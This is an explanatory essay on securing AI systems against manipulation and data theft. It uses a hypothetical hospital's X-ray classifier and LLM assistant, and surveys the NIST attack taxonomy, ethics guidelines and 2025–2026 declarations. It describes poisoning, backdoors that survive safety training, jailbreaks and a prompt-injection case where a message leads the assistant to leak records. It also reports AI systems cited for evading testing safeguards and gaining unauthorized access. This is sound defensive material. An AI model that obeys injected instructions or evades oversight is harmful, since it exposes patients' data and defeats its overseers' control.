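# Protecting AI systems from outside manipulation and data theft as a requirement of AI ethics

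## The parts of an AI system and the attackers it faces

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence (AI) systems against people who try to change what the systems do or steal the data they hold. Most AI ethics guidelines include it in some form. Much of the work, such as managing passwords, installing updates, keeping backups and locking server rooms, is the same as for any other software. Modern AI adds a difficulty because a computer derives the system's behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. An attacker can change the behaviour by tampering with the examples, and can sometimes recover the examples by studying how the system behaves.

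A hypothetical hospital has two AI systems, an X-ray classifier and an assistant. The classifier flags chest images that show signs of pneumonia so that radiologists read them first. The hospital trained it on images of its own past patients. The assistant reads patients' messages, searches their records for the information it needs, and replies. It runs on a large language model, a model that produces text. An outside company trained that model, and the hospital wrote its instructions and connected it to the records.

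### How a model is trained and used

A model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. To train the classifier, the hospital collects old X-rays, and radiologists label each one "pneumonia" or "clear". A training program feeds an image into the model, which returns a probability of pneumonia, and a formula called the loss measures how far that probability lies from the label. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, it searches for the weights w that minimise

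(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_w(xᵢ) the model's output, ℓ the loss and n the number of images. Only images and labels enter this sum. The model therefore comes to rely on any pattern that lowers the loss, whether the pattern has to do with lungs or with a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner. If a label is wrong, the weights shift towards the wrong answer.

Once training ends, the model's weights usually stay fixed. A radiographer then submits a new, unlabelled image, and the model returns a probability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these phases the training stage and the deployment stage.

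A language model learns in much the same way, but from different material. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet. A shorter round of training on sample answers and human ratings then trains it to behave more as the developer wants. In use, the hospital's software places standing instructions (the system prompt) before each patient's message and adds passages from the patient's record. The assistant is also an AI agent, which means it takes actions with tools. The software sends the model a prompt, carries out the search or reply that the model's output calls for, and adds the result to the next prompt. The instructions, message and record all reach the model as one stream of text. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, language models have no separate channel for instructions, and many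 of their weaknesses follow from that.

### What an outsider can reach

An AI system consists of a model and the data, software, hardware and connections through which people use it. Outsiders can access some of these parts far more easily than others.

The classifier's training data sit in the hospital's archive, so an attacker needs a way into the archive or into the process that adds images and labels to it. The text used to train the assistant's language model is much more exposed, since anyone can publish on the web. Each model's weights are stored in a file. An attacker who copies the file can run the model, and altering the file changes how the model behaves. A dishonest supplier could alter it before delivery.

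The assistant and the classifier are designed to accept outside input. Any patient can write to the assistant, and images that a patient brings from another clinic become input to the classifier. Stored records are the most obvious target for theft, but the logs deserve equal attention because they contain messages, search results and replies, and are often kept where fewer people think to guard them. The system also depends on servers, program libraries, user accounts and the link to the mail system. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on these parts to traditional cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The hospital has to defend against both kinds, because an attacker will use whichever is easier.

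Some of these attacks require no break-in. Kendra Albert of the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic told SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, that attacking a model is "much more like playing Go Fish" than hacking a computer. The attacker asks permitted questions and learns from the answers.

### Security, safety and robustness

Security engineers aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that data stay secret, so that strangers cannot read a patient's record, for example. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay unaltered, so that an image classifier still works as its builders intended. Availability means that the system stays usable, so that an assistant responds when people need it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, calls systems "secure" if they maintain all three by preventing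 unauthorised access and use.

Safety is the avoidance of unintended harm from the system's own functioning. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, and illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has garbled anything. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The remedy differs even when the channel and the damage are identical, because an opponent, unlike noise, reacts to a defence.

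Robustness is the ability to keep working as intended under unusual or hostile conditions, so it covers both accidents and attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give an example of an unintended disturbance in which a new X-ray machine produces images that look slightly different from those in the training data, and the model's performance drops. An attacker who doctors an image exploits a similar weakness on purpose, but EU law uses "robustness" only for unintended disturbances. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A classifier that consistently misses pneumonia in the same group of patients, whichever machine is used, is robust but still harms them.

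Security breaches and safety failures can overlap. If an intruder alters the classifier's weights and a pneumonia goes unread, the hospital has suffered both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that usage varies, and that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. Their own distinction is also hard to apply at first, because when a reply goes to the wrong patient, nobody yet knows whether anyone intended it. The distinction is still useful for planning. NIST is considering a similar one for its incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity and possibly another for misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

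### Why a learned behaviour has no faulty line to correct

Suppose the classifier calls an image clear whenever a small white square appears in one corner. In an ordinary program, an engineer could look for the faulty line of code, rewrite it and test the result. The classifier's behaviour arises from many weights acting together, and the same weights help it classify every other image. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for planted flaws as they often can with open-source software.

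More training can fail to remove planted behaviours. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behaviours survived both later training for a new use and extra safety training. Even if the hospital finds the bad images and deletes them from the archive, their influence remains in the model's weights. Removing it exactly requires retraining the model from scratch or from a saved copy that predates the bad data. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to approximate the same result, with weaker guarantees.

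Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but the learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proof, and engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, so testing is still useful where it makes an attack require more resources than an attacker will commit.

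AI incidents are also harder to diagnose. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop observed that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage a bad output can do.

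### Drawing up a threat model

A hospital cannot defend everything against everyone, so it needs a threat model, which sets out what it wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker knows and can do. Lin and colleagues name three necessary ingredients: a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. The adversaries they list include hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. An employee who looks up a neighbour's record out of curiosity also belongs on the list, because the hospital never authorised that use.

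The rest of this section uses the vocabulary of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2. NIST published the current edition in March 2025, and Vassilev and colleagues have since corrected it but not replaced it. This edition renames a class of attacks from "abuse", the term in the January 2024 edition, to "misuse" and adds material on AI agents, as SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes. The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the classifier, from generative AI, such as the assistant, and sorts attacks by aim, stage, access and knowledge.

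Attackers may aim to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, and these three aims correspond to the aims of security. "Privacy" here replaces confidentiality and covers secrets about the model as well as about people. Generative AI adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for instance to obtain dosing advice that the hospital has told the assistant never to give.

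At the training stage, the main attacks are these, with their usual aims in brackets:

- Data poisoning: altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves (integrity or availability).
- Backdoor poisoning: planting a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger (mostly integrity).
- Model poisoning: altering the weights themselves, for example before a supplier delivers them (integrity or availability).

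Once the system is in use, the list grows:

- Evasion: submitting an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong (integrity).
- Prompt injection: hiding instructions in content that a language model reads and then follows against its user's wishes (any of the four aims).
- Jailbreaking: wording a request so that a language model drops its restrictions (misuse).
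- Energy-latency attack: sending inputs that consume so much computation that the system slows down (availability).
- Membership inference: working out whether a given person's record was in the training data (privacy).
- Training data extraction: drawing training examples back out of a generative model (privacy).
- Property inference: learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients from one group (privacy).
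- Model extraction: working out a model's weights or design, or building a near-equivalent, from its answers (privacy).
- Prompt extraction: getting a language model to reveal its standing instructions (privacy).

Which of these attacks a person can attempt depends on their access. Poisoning requires control of the weights, the training code or some of the training data. Many of the others require only what the taxonomy calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, which every patient with a login to the assistant has. Indirect prompt injection requires control of a document or message the model will read, which an outsider can get by sending an email.

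Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the normal interface. Grey-box attacks lie between, as when someone knows the design but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. A hospital should also consider crude attacks. In one case Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using sophisticated mathematics.

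Applied to the hospital, the exercise gives a table like this one.

| Asset | Likely attacker | Route | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that the assistant can search | Stranger posing as a patient | Prompt injection in a message | Patients whose records leak |
| Correct X-ray readings | Insider or supplier with access to the training archive | Data or backdoor poisoning | Patient whose pneumonia goes unread |
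| Correct X-ray readings | Fraudster seeking a false diagnosis | Evasion with a doctored image | Insurer, and patients pushed down the queue |
| Secrecy of who is in the training data | Insurer or employer holding a person's X-ray | Membership inference through queries | Former patient |
| Classifier's weights | Competitor or thief | Model extraction, or theft of the file | Hospital, and patients if the copy reveals their data |
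| Logs of messages and replies | Criminal who sells data | Ordinary break-in | Patients and staff |
| A working assistant | Extortionist | Energy-latency attack | Patients waiting for an answer |

The stranger posing as a patient wants other people's records, knows nothing about the language model, and can only send it a message. This is a black-box attack on privacy at the stage of use, and it is among the least demanding attacks in the table. The system is vulnerable because the model reads the stranger's text in the same stream as the hospital's instructions and can also search records and send mail. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same arrangement in an email assistant, where an attacker's message prompts the assistant to forward the user's mail. They also note that the victim is often the system's own user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

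The harm from membership inference depends on the training data. For most of the hospital's patients, presence in the data reveals little more than that they once had a chest X-ray there. If the hospital had taken its images from a study of a rare disease, presence alone would disclose a diagnosis, and membership inference would become the top concern.

The taxonomy gives no ranking of this kind and, by design, does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use. The hospital has to write down its own answer, including which attackers it will not defend against and why, and revisit it whenever it connects the assistant to something new. An assistant that can only draft replies for a nurse to approve has a different threat model from one that sends them itself, even if both run on the same weights.

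## Finding out what the ethics guidelines ask

The hospital's threat model lists assets and attackers, but it does not settle how much protection the hospital owes, or to whom. The hospital can look for an answer in ethics guidelines. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of them, nearly all without legal force. For each one, the hospital needs to find out which assets the authors want organisations to protect, against whom, for whose benefit, and how much protection they consider enough. Authors tend to specify the assets but are vague about the level of protection.

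### The European experts' guidelines

The European Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI, and in December 2018 the group published draft ethics guidelines. More than 500 organisations and individuals commented, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the summary on the official web page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements. Security comes under two of them, "technical robustness and safety" and "privacy and data governance".

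The web page says little about attackers. Its summary of the robustness requirement calls for "resilient and secure" systems with a fallback plan, and gives preventing unintentional harm as the reason. The full guidelines have a section on "resilience to attack and security", which describes attacks on the data (data poisoning), on the model (which it calls model leakage) and on the underlying software and hardware. The guidelines warn that an attack can change a system's decisions or shut it down. They also ask developers to anticipate abuse by malicious users, which can happen without a break-in, as when a patient talks the assistant into giving forbidden dosing advice.

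The privacy requirement covers the confidentiality of patients' records. The experts ask organisations to set rules on who may see personal data and when, and to restrict access to qualified staff who need it. Such rules would bar an employee from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity. The requirement also covers the integrity of data. The experts warn that malicious data can change a system's behaviour, particularly if the system keeps learning while in use, and they ask organisations to test and document their data at every step from planning to deployment. This also applies to systems acquired from elsewhere, so the hospital cannot leave the assistant's language model entirely to its supplier.

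Poisoned images in the X-ray archive count as an attack under the robustness requirement and as a failure of data quality under the privacy requirement. If a hospital assigns robustness to its engineers and privacy to its data protection officer, each might assume the other is checking the archive.

The experts wrote before assistants like the hospital's existed and do not mention prompt injection, but their general wording covers it because they ask for protection against any vulnerability that an adversary could exploit. They derive the robustness requirement from a principle of preventing harm, including harm to people's physical and mental integrity. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published on the same day, endorsed the seven requirements and referred to the safety of "all concerned". That includes a patient who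 has never heard of the classifier that reads their X-ray.

The Commission's paper contains two different standards for how much protection AI systems need. The Commission says systems should be "secure enough" to withstand both overt attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms, and it leaves the meaning of "enough" to the context. It gives the example of a system that recommends an unsuitable book, which is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses a cancer and so could be supervised less. By that reasoning, the classifier needs far stronger protection than the software that sorts the hospital's library. But the Commission also asks for safety and security mechanisms, built in from the design stage, that make systems "verifiably safe at every step". Nobody can currently verify that a learned model has no exploitable weakness, so no hospital could meet that standard if a regulator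 took it literally.

The experts' practical suggestions are easier to achieve. They recommend letting a trusted "red team" try to break the system and offering outsiders rewards, called "bug bounties", for reporting flaws. They also want designers to make sure a system can shut down safely and resume work after an attack. These suggestions created no legal duty. However, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, and the European Commission describes the requirements as a guide for its later legislation.

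### What the OECD changed in 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", an AI system should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable risk throughout its life, in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

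The principle does not mention attackers, but the terms "misuse" and "adverse conditions" cover attacks. Which attacks count as foreseeable will change over time. A hospital that connected a language model to patient records in 2019 might have said it did not know about prompt injection, but it could hardly say so now. People can also disagree about which risks are "unreasonable", because they differ on how much expense a given reduction in risk is worth.

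The OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024, and *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the changes. The 2019 text said systems should be secure, but the only unreasonable risks it ruled out were safety risks. The revised text rules out unreasonable "safety and/or security risks", a small addition that matters for data theft. Someone who copies the hospital's chat logs may leave both systems working perfectly and injure nobody physically. That theft is plainly a security risk under the revised text, whereas on a narrow reading of the 2019 sentence it was not a safety risk.

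The phrase "digital security" is harder to trace. In 2019, a paragraph of principle 1.4 asked organisations to manage risks systematically at each phase of a system's life, including risks to privacy and digital security. Giardini and Fritz explain that the revision moved risk management to principle 1.5, on accountability. The list of risks there now includes "security" rather than "digital security", which appears only in the preamble. If anything, this broadens the duty, because "security" can also cover a stolen laptop or an unlocked server room. But a hospital that consults only principle 1.4, which has "security" in its title, will miss the instruction to manage security risks.

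In principle 1.4, a paragraph on control replaced the one on risk management. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or retire it safely. So someone on night duty at the hospital must be able to cut off the assistant's access to the records if it starts sending them to strangers. Under principle 1.2, there should now be safeguards against intentional misuse that are "consistent with the state of the art", so a defence that was adequate when the hospital installed it can later fall below the standard even if it hasn't changed.

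The OECD addresses its principles to everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, according to their role. The hospital and the supplier of its language model therefore both have duties, though the Recommendation does not divide those duties between them.

### From broad principles to locked-up weights

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its principle of safety and security separates "unwanted harms (safety risks)" from "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)", which is close to Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent. The member states want both avoided and, where they arise, eliminated, to protect people, the environment and ecosystems. Elimination is a demanding goal because engineers cannot list all of a model's weaknesses. The only means the principle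 describes is privacy-protective access to good training data. This would help the hospital keep its X-ray archive clean and private, but it would not protect the assistant from a hostile message.

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published the much more concrete *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its sixth action asks them to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access, to guard against unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release", which would include an employee deciding to publish them. The code also asks for a process for managing vulnerabilities and regular reviews of the security measures.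 How strong the measures should be again depends on "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

The hospital does not develop advanced AI, so the code applies to its supplier and not to the hospital. The hospital can still use the code as a list of questions to ask before signing a contract. The classifier's weights should be guarded mainly because they might reveal something about the patients whose images were used to train it. A stolen copy would give a thief no capability more dangerous than interpreting chest X-rays.

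In China, an expert committee set up under the science ministry issued *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The committee forbids people who work with AI from illegally collecting or using personal information, including by stealing, altering or leaking it, so the rule concerns wrongdoing by the organisation that runs a system as much as by outsiders. In a separate article, the committee asks designers to make systems more resilient and resistant to interference, and to make them verifiable and auditable "gradually", a more modest demand than UNESCO's call to eliminate security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose between them, and an English reader may mistake a general wish for safe AI for a demand for protection against attackers, or the reverse.

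Company principles can be even vaguer. In its 2018 principles, Google promised "strong safety and security practices" to avoid *unintended* results that create risks of harm. On a strict reading, that promise does not mention attackers. Google's 2025 version commits the company to "promoting privacy and security" and to investing in safety and security research. It still does not specify an attacker or a level of protection, so a customer could not use it to show that Google had fallen short.

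### Security in the declarations of 2025 and 2026

International declarations have since multiplied, and the meaning of "security" in them has shifted. In February 2025, participants from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released afterwards, lists making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" among its priorities. In Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement*, the point on trust and safety welcomes earlier voluntary commitments on AI safety and then covers information integrity and transparency, but it gives no instructions on protecting a database.

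*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on the most capable AI models at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The signatories cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". These are intrusions by AI systems, not attacks on them. The signatories want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. On the same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

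The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This list comes from a Canadian government statement summarised in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list and may only have attended the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

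The fullest account of the commitments is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a communiqué from the French presidency. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The evaluations will focus on loss of control over AI systems and on malicious uses, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and building in a way to interrupt them. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cybersecurity incidents.

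These commitments mainly concern harm a powerful model might do to the public, or help someone else do, whereas the hospital is concerned with what a stranger might do to its assistant. They can still help the hospital if the company behind its language model has signed. The hospital can then ask for the promised disclosures. Evaluation results are also supposed to go into a public repository in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare different suppliers' models. The hospital could also learn about a newly discovered attack from early warnings before someone tries it on the assistant.

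BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without wider support, above all from the United States and China. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. His criticism also applies to every other text described so far. The Call does at least name companies that have made specific promises, which journalists and customers can check.

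A less publicised agreement, the AI security partnership that the United Kingdom and Canada renewed in the autumn of 2026, may be more useful to the hospital. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) lists common, interoperable security standards as the partnership's first area of work, and a technical standard can specify tests and controls in a way that a declaration by heads of government cannot.

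Set side by side, the texts differ most in whom they treat as the threat.

| Text | Assets | Threat | Beneficiaries | Amount of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Data, model, software, hardware | Adversaries, abusive users, staff with no need for access | Everyone the system affects | In proportion to the risk |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Proper functioning of the system | Foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | People and the planet | No "unreasonable" risk |
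| UNESCO, 2021 | AI systems throughout their life | Attackers in general | People, environment and ecosystems | Prevention and elimination |
| G7 code, 2023 | Weights, algorithms, servers, datasets | Outsiders and insiders | Society at large | Appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Chinese norms, 2021 | Personal information, working systems | Data thieves, including operators; interference | People whose data the system uses | Gradual improvement |
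| Google, 2025 | Privacy, security, intellectual property | None specified | Users and society | None specified |
| UN joint statement, 2026 | Real-world computer systems | Highly capable AI systems | The public | For a future institution to set |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Citizens, businesses, institutions | Malicious users, AI systems beyond control | The same citizens, businesses and institutions | For a future common framework to set |

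The hospital can follow the EU, OECD and G7 texts by estimating the harm that an attack would do and matching the protection to that harm. The last column does not give it a numerical target.

### Counting how often guidelines mention security

Several researchers have collected guidelines and counted how many mention security. Their results run from 8% to 81%, mainly because they counted different things.

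Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, recorded which principles appeared in 36 prominent documents and grouped related principles into themes. They counted a document towards the theme of "safety and security" if it contained any of the theme's principles, and 81% of the documents did. The principle of security, which they understood as an AI system's resistance to external threats, appeared in 24 documents (67%). Only three (8%) included the principle of security by design, which means building in protection from the start and which the European Commission also endorsed in 2019.

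Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, searched systematically for guidelines, found 84, and sorted their contents into broad ethical values. They do not report a separate figure for security, which they group with safety, precaution and the prevention of harm in general under "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm. They found this value in 60 of the 84 documents (71%). The 60 would include a guideline that contains only a rule that AI must never injure anyone, so the number that include protection against attack could be much lower.

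Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and put safety and cybersecurity in one row of his table. The preprint lists 15 guidelines in that row, or 68%. A later summary gives 73%, which would be 16. With a sample this small, a judgement about one document can move the figure by about five percentage points.

The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues, examined 200 documents. It also uses the broadest category, which combines reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, and 78% of the documents fell into that category.

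| Review | Documents | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Theme of safety and security | 81% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Security | 67% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Security by design | 8% |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Non-maleficence | 71% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Safety and cybersecurity | 68% or 73% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness | 78% |

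These figures are not comparable enough to average, or to show that interest in security rose from 71% in 2019 to 78% in 2023. The categories differ, and the samples overlap, since well-known texts such as the EU group's guidelines appear in more than one of them. The researchers also chose their documents in different ways. A collection of prominent texts will lean towards governments and large companies, whose lawyers and engineers are likely to think of security, while a wider search also includes short statements from small organisations.

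The OECD revision shows how much depends on the way requirements are sorted. Giardini and Fritz use a database that matches 74 kinds of regulatory requirement, drawn from AI rules around the world, to the OECD's principles. When the OECD moved risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5, Giardini and Fritz re-sorted the database to match. Although no country had changed its rules, the share of requirements under "robustness, security and safety" fell by 7%, and by 19% for Canada, while accountability rose to 32% of the total.

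The 67% from Fjeld and colleagues is the best of these figures for how many guidelines ask for protection against outsiders, because theirs is the only review of the four that counts security separately from safety. It is based on 36 documents, none later than 2020, and includes any document that mentions security, however briefly. Google's single phrase of 2018 would count the same as the G7's detailed paragraph on weights, servers and insiders. None of the four reviews covers the declarations of 2025 and 2026. Anyone who updates the count will have to decide whether to group texts about AI systems that break into other people's computers with texts about protecting AI systems from people.

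## Deciding whose interests the protection must serve

The guidelines mostly treat security as a way to prevent harm and say little about why an organisation owes that protection to anyone but itself. The reasons matter when protection is expensive, or when the people a system affects would be better off if its protection failed. Writers on cybersecurity ethics have argued for security in some detail, and critics have found weak points in their arguments.

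### Why other people have a claim to protection

*A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (Formosa, Wilson and Richards, 2021) connects each aim of security with a harm. People suffer when an attack shuts down a service, a hacker modifies files, or someone improperly obtains patients' records. The harm may be physical, financial or psychological, as when a person learns that strangers have read about their illness. At the hospital, a classifier that someone has tampered with could leave a scan showing pneumonia unread, and a leaked message could tell a violent partner about a pregnancy.

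Other ethical safeguards also depend on security. According to SHERPA's *Security*, a recommendation from a European research project on the ethics of AI, most measures that protect ethics and human rights work only if the underlying technology is intact and dependable. Suppose the hospital tests the classifier and finds that it misses pneumonia equally rarely in men and women. If an intruder then replaces the weights file, that result no longer applies to the model in use. An access log is likewise unreliable if a thief can edit it. Most safeguards that engineers build depend on security in this way, but some other safeguards do not. For example, a patient can still complain to a court when the hospital's servers are down.

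Patients cannot protect the data the hospital holds about them. A patient can choose a good password but cannot inspect the X-ray archive, update a server or decide which records the assistant may search. Most patients also cannot refuse to hand over their data, because doctors need it to treat them. The hospital controls these systems, so it has the duty to protect the data.

Formosa and colleagues sort such concerns under five principles from a framework for AI ethics. The framework combines four principles from medical ethics with a fifth, explicability.

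| Principle | What Formosa and colleagues ask of security | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Promote people's well-being | Patients describe symptoms frankly because they trust the assistant |
| Non-maleficence | Avoid intentional harm and avoid making lives worse overall | Nobody can tamper with an X-ray reading |
| Autonomy | Let people make informed decisions about technology in their lives | Patients have a say in who sees their records |
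| Justice | Promote fairness and equal access | Elderly patients can manage the login |
| Explicability | Be intelligible, and make clear who is accountable | A named manager answers for a breach |

Privacy has no row of its own because Formosa and colleagues find it under all five principles. The principles can also conflict. Requiring a phone code as well as a password keeps out thieves, but it may also keep out elderly patients, who often need their records most. Formosa and colleagues give no formula for such cases. The five principles have equal standing and their weight varies with the situation, so someone has to judge each case. The framework is therefore most useful for noticing whose interests a security plan has left out.

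### Whether self-interest would be enough

A sceptic could still doubt that ethics adds anything, since any sensible firm protects its own product. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the EU's AI Act, partly supports this view. It estimates that making an AI system accurate and robust costs up to €10,733, about 6% of an assumed average development cost of €170,000. It counts this as an extra cost only for companies that do not follow standard business procedures, because other companies would have to make their products work anyway.

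The Commission still wanted the requirement in law because "substandard operators" needed to improve their procedures, according to an annex to the assessment cited by Nolte and colleagues. Patients cannot tell whether such an operator supplied their hospital's software.

Even a well-run firm can spend too little. Flechais and Chalhoub (2023), in *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics*, draw on the ethics of risk, a branch of philosophy that asks who may impose risks on whom. They point out that when a company underinvests in security, the harm may fall on its customers and not on the company. A hospital that considers only its own interests will buy a safeguard if

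c < Δp × L_h

where c is the yearly cost, Δp the reduction in the yearly probability of a breach, and L_h the hospital's own loss from a breach. If the hospital also counts the patients' loss, L_p, the condition becomes

c < Δp × (L_h + L_p)

Suppose a safeguard costs €30,000 a year and cuts the annual probability of a breach from 10% to 5%. A breach would cost the hospital €200,000 and its patients €2 million. The safeguard saves the hospital an expected €10,000 a year, so a self-interested hospital would decline it, even though it saves the hospital and its patients an expected €110,000 a year in total.

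Fines and compensation narrow this gap, but only when somebody discovers the breach and traces it to the hospital. The calculation also assumes that a disclosed diagnosis has a price, an assumption Flechais and Chalhoub list among the common fallacies about risk. It is therefore more useful for showing which way self-interest errs than for setting a budget.

The claim that firms already have to make their products work is even weaker for data theft. A firm whose classifier misreads X-rays loses customers, but customers may never learn that a thief has copied the training images.

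### Systems that people have reason to resist

A harder objection is that a secure system may be unjust. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived". Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask whom the agency wanted the technology to be safe from. Their main example is facial recognition. The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and security engineers would call both attackers.

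Several attacks in the hospital's threat model have legitimate uses elsewhere, and a defence that blocks the attacks also blocks those uses. Albert and colleagues suggest that a person could use membership inference to learn whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph, and then decide whether to sue. A photographer at a demonstration could alter pictures before posting them so that software fails to detect faces. Where lenders use a secret model to decide who gets credit, extracting a copy may be one of the few ways to find out whether race or gender affects the decisions.

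Albert and colleagues also describe how defences might escalate. Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered ones. The protesters try clothing and then spectacles with patterns that confuse the software, and the state turns to scanning irises or analysing how people walk. Albert and colleagues offer this scenario as an illustration and admit that it may seem far-fetched. But an operator whose system people can fool does have a reason to collect more intimate data about them.

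The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that securing a system is always good. It weakens the arguments from harm and dependence less, because those arguments concern people, and a system should be protected only for the sake of the people it serves. If a police force runs a facial recognition system that it ought not to have, nobody owes the force help in keeping it accurate or online. The people in its database are still owed protection from criminals who would steal their faces and addresses. An engineer could, without inconsistency, encrypt that database but refuse to improve the software's recognition of masked faces.

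Some defences both protect people and keep information from them. Blocking membership inference, for example, stops a stranger from learning that a person is in the database, but it also stops that person from finding out. A legal right to ask the operator would serve the person better than a weakness anyone can exploit, provided someone independent can check the answer.

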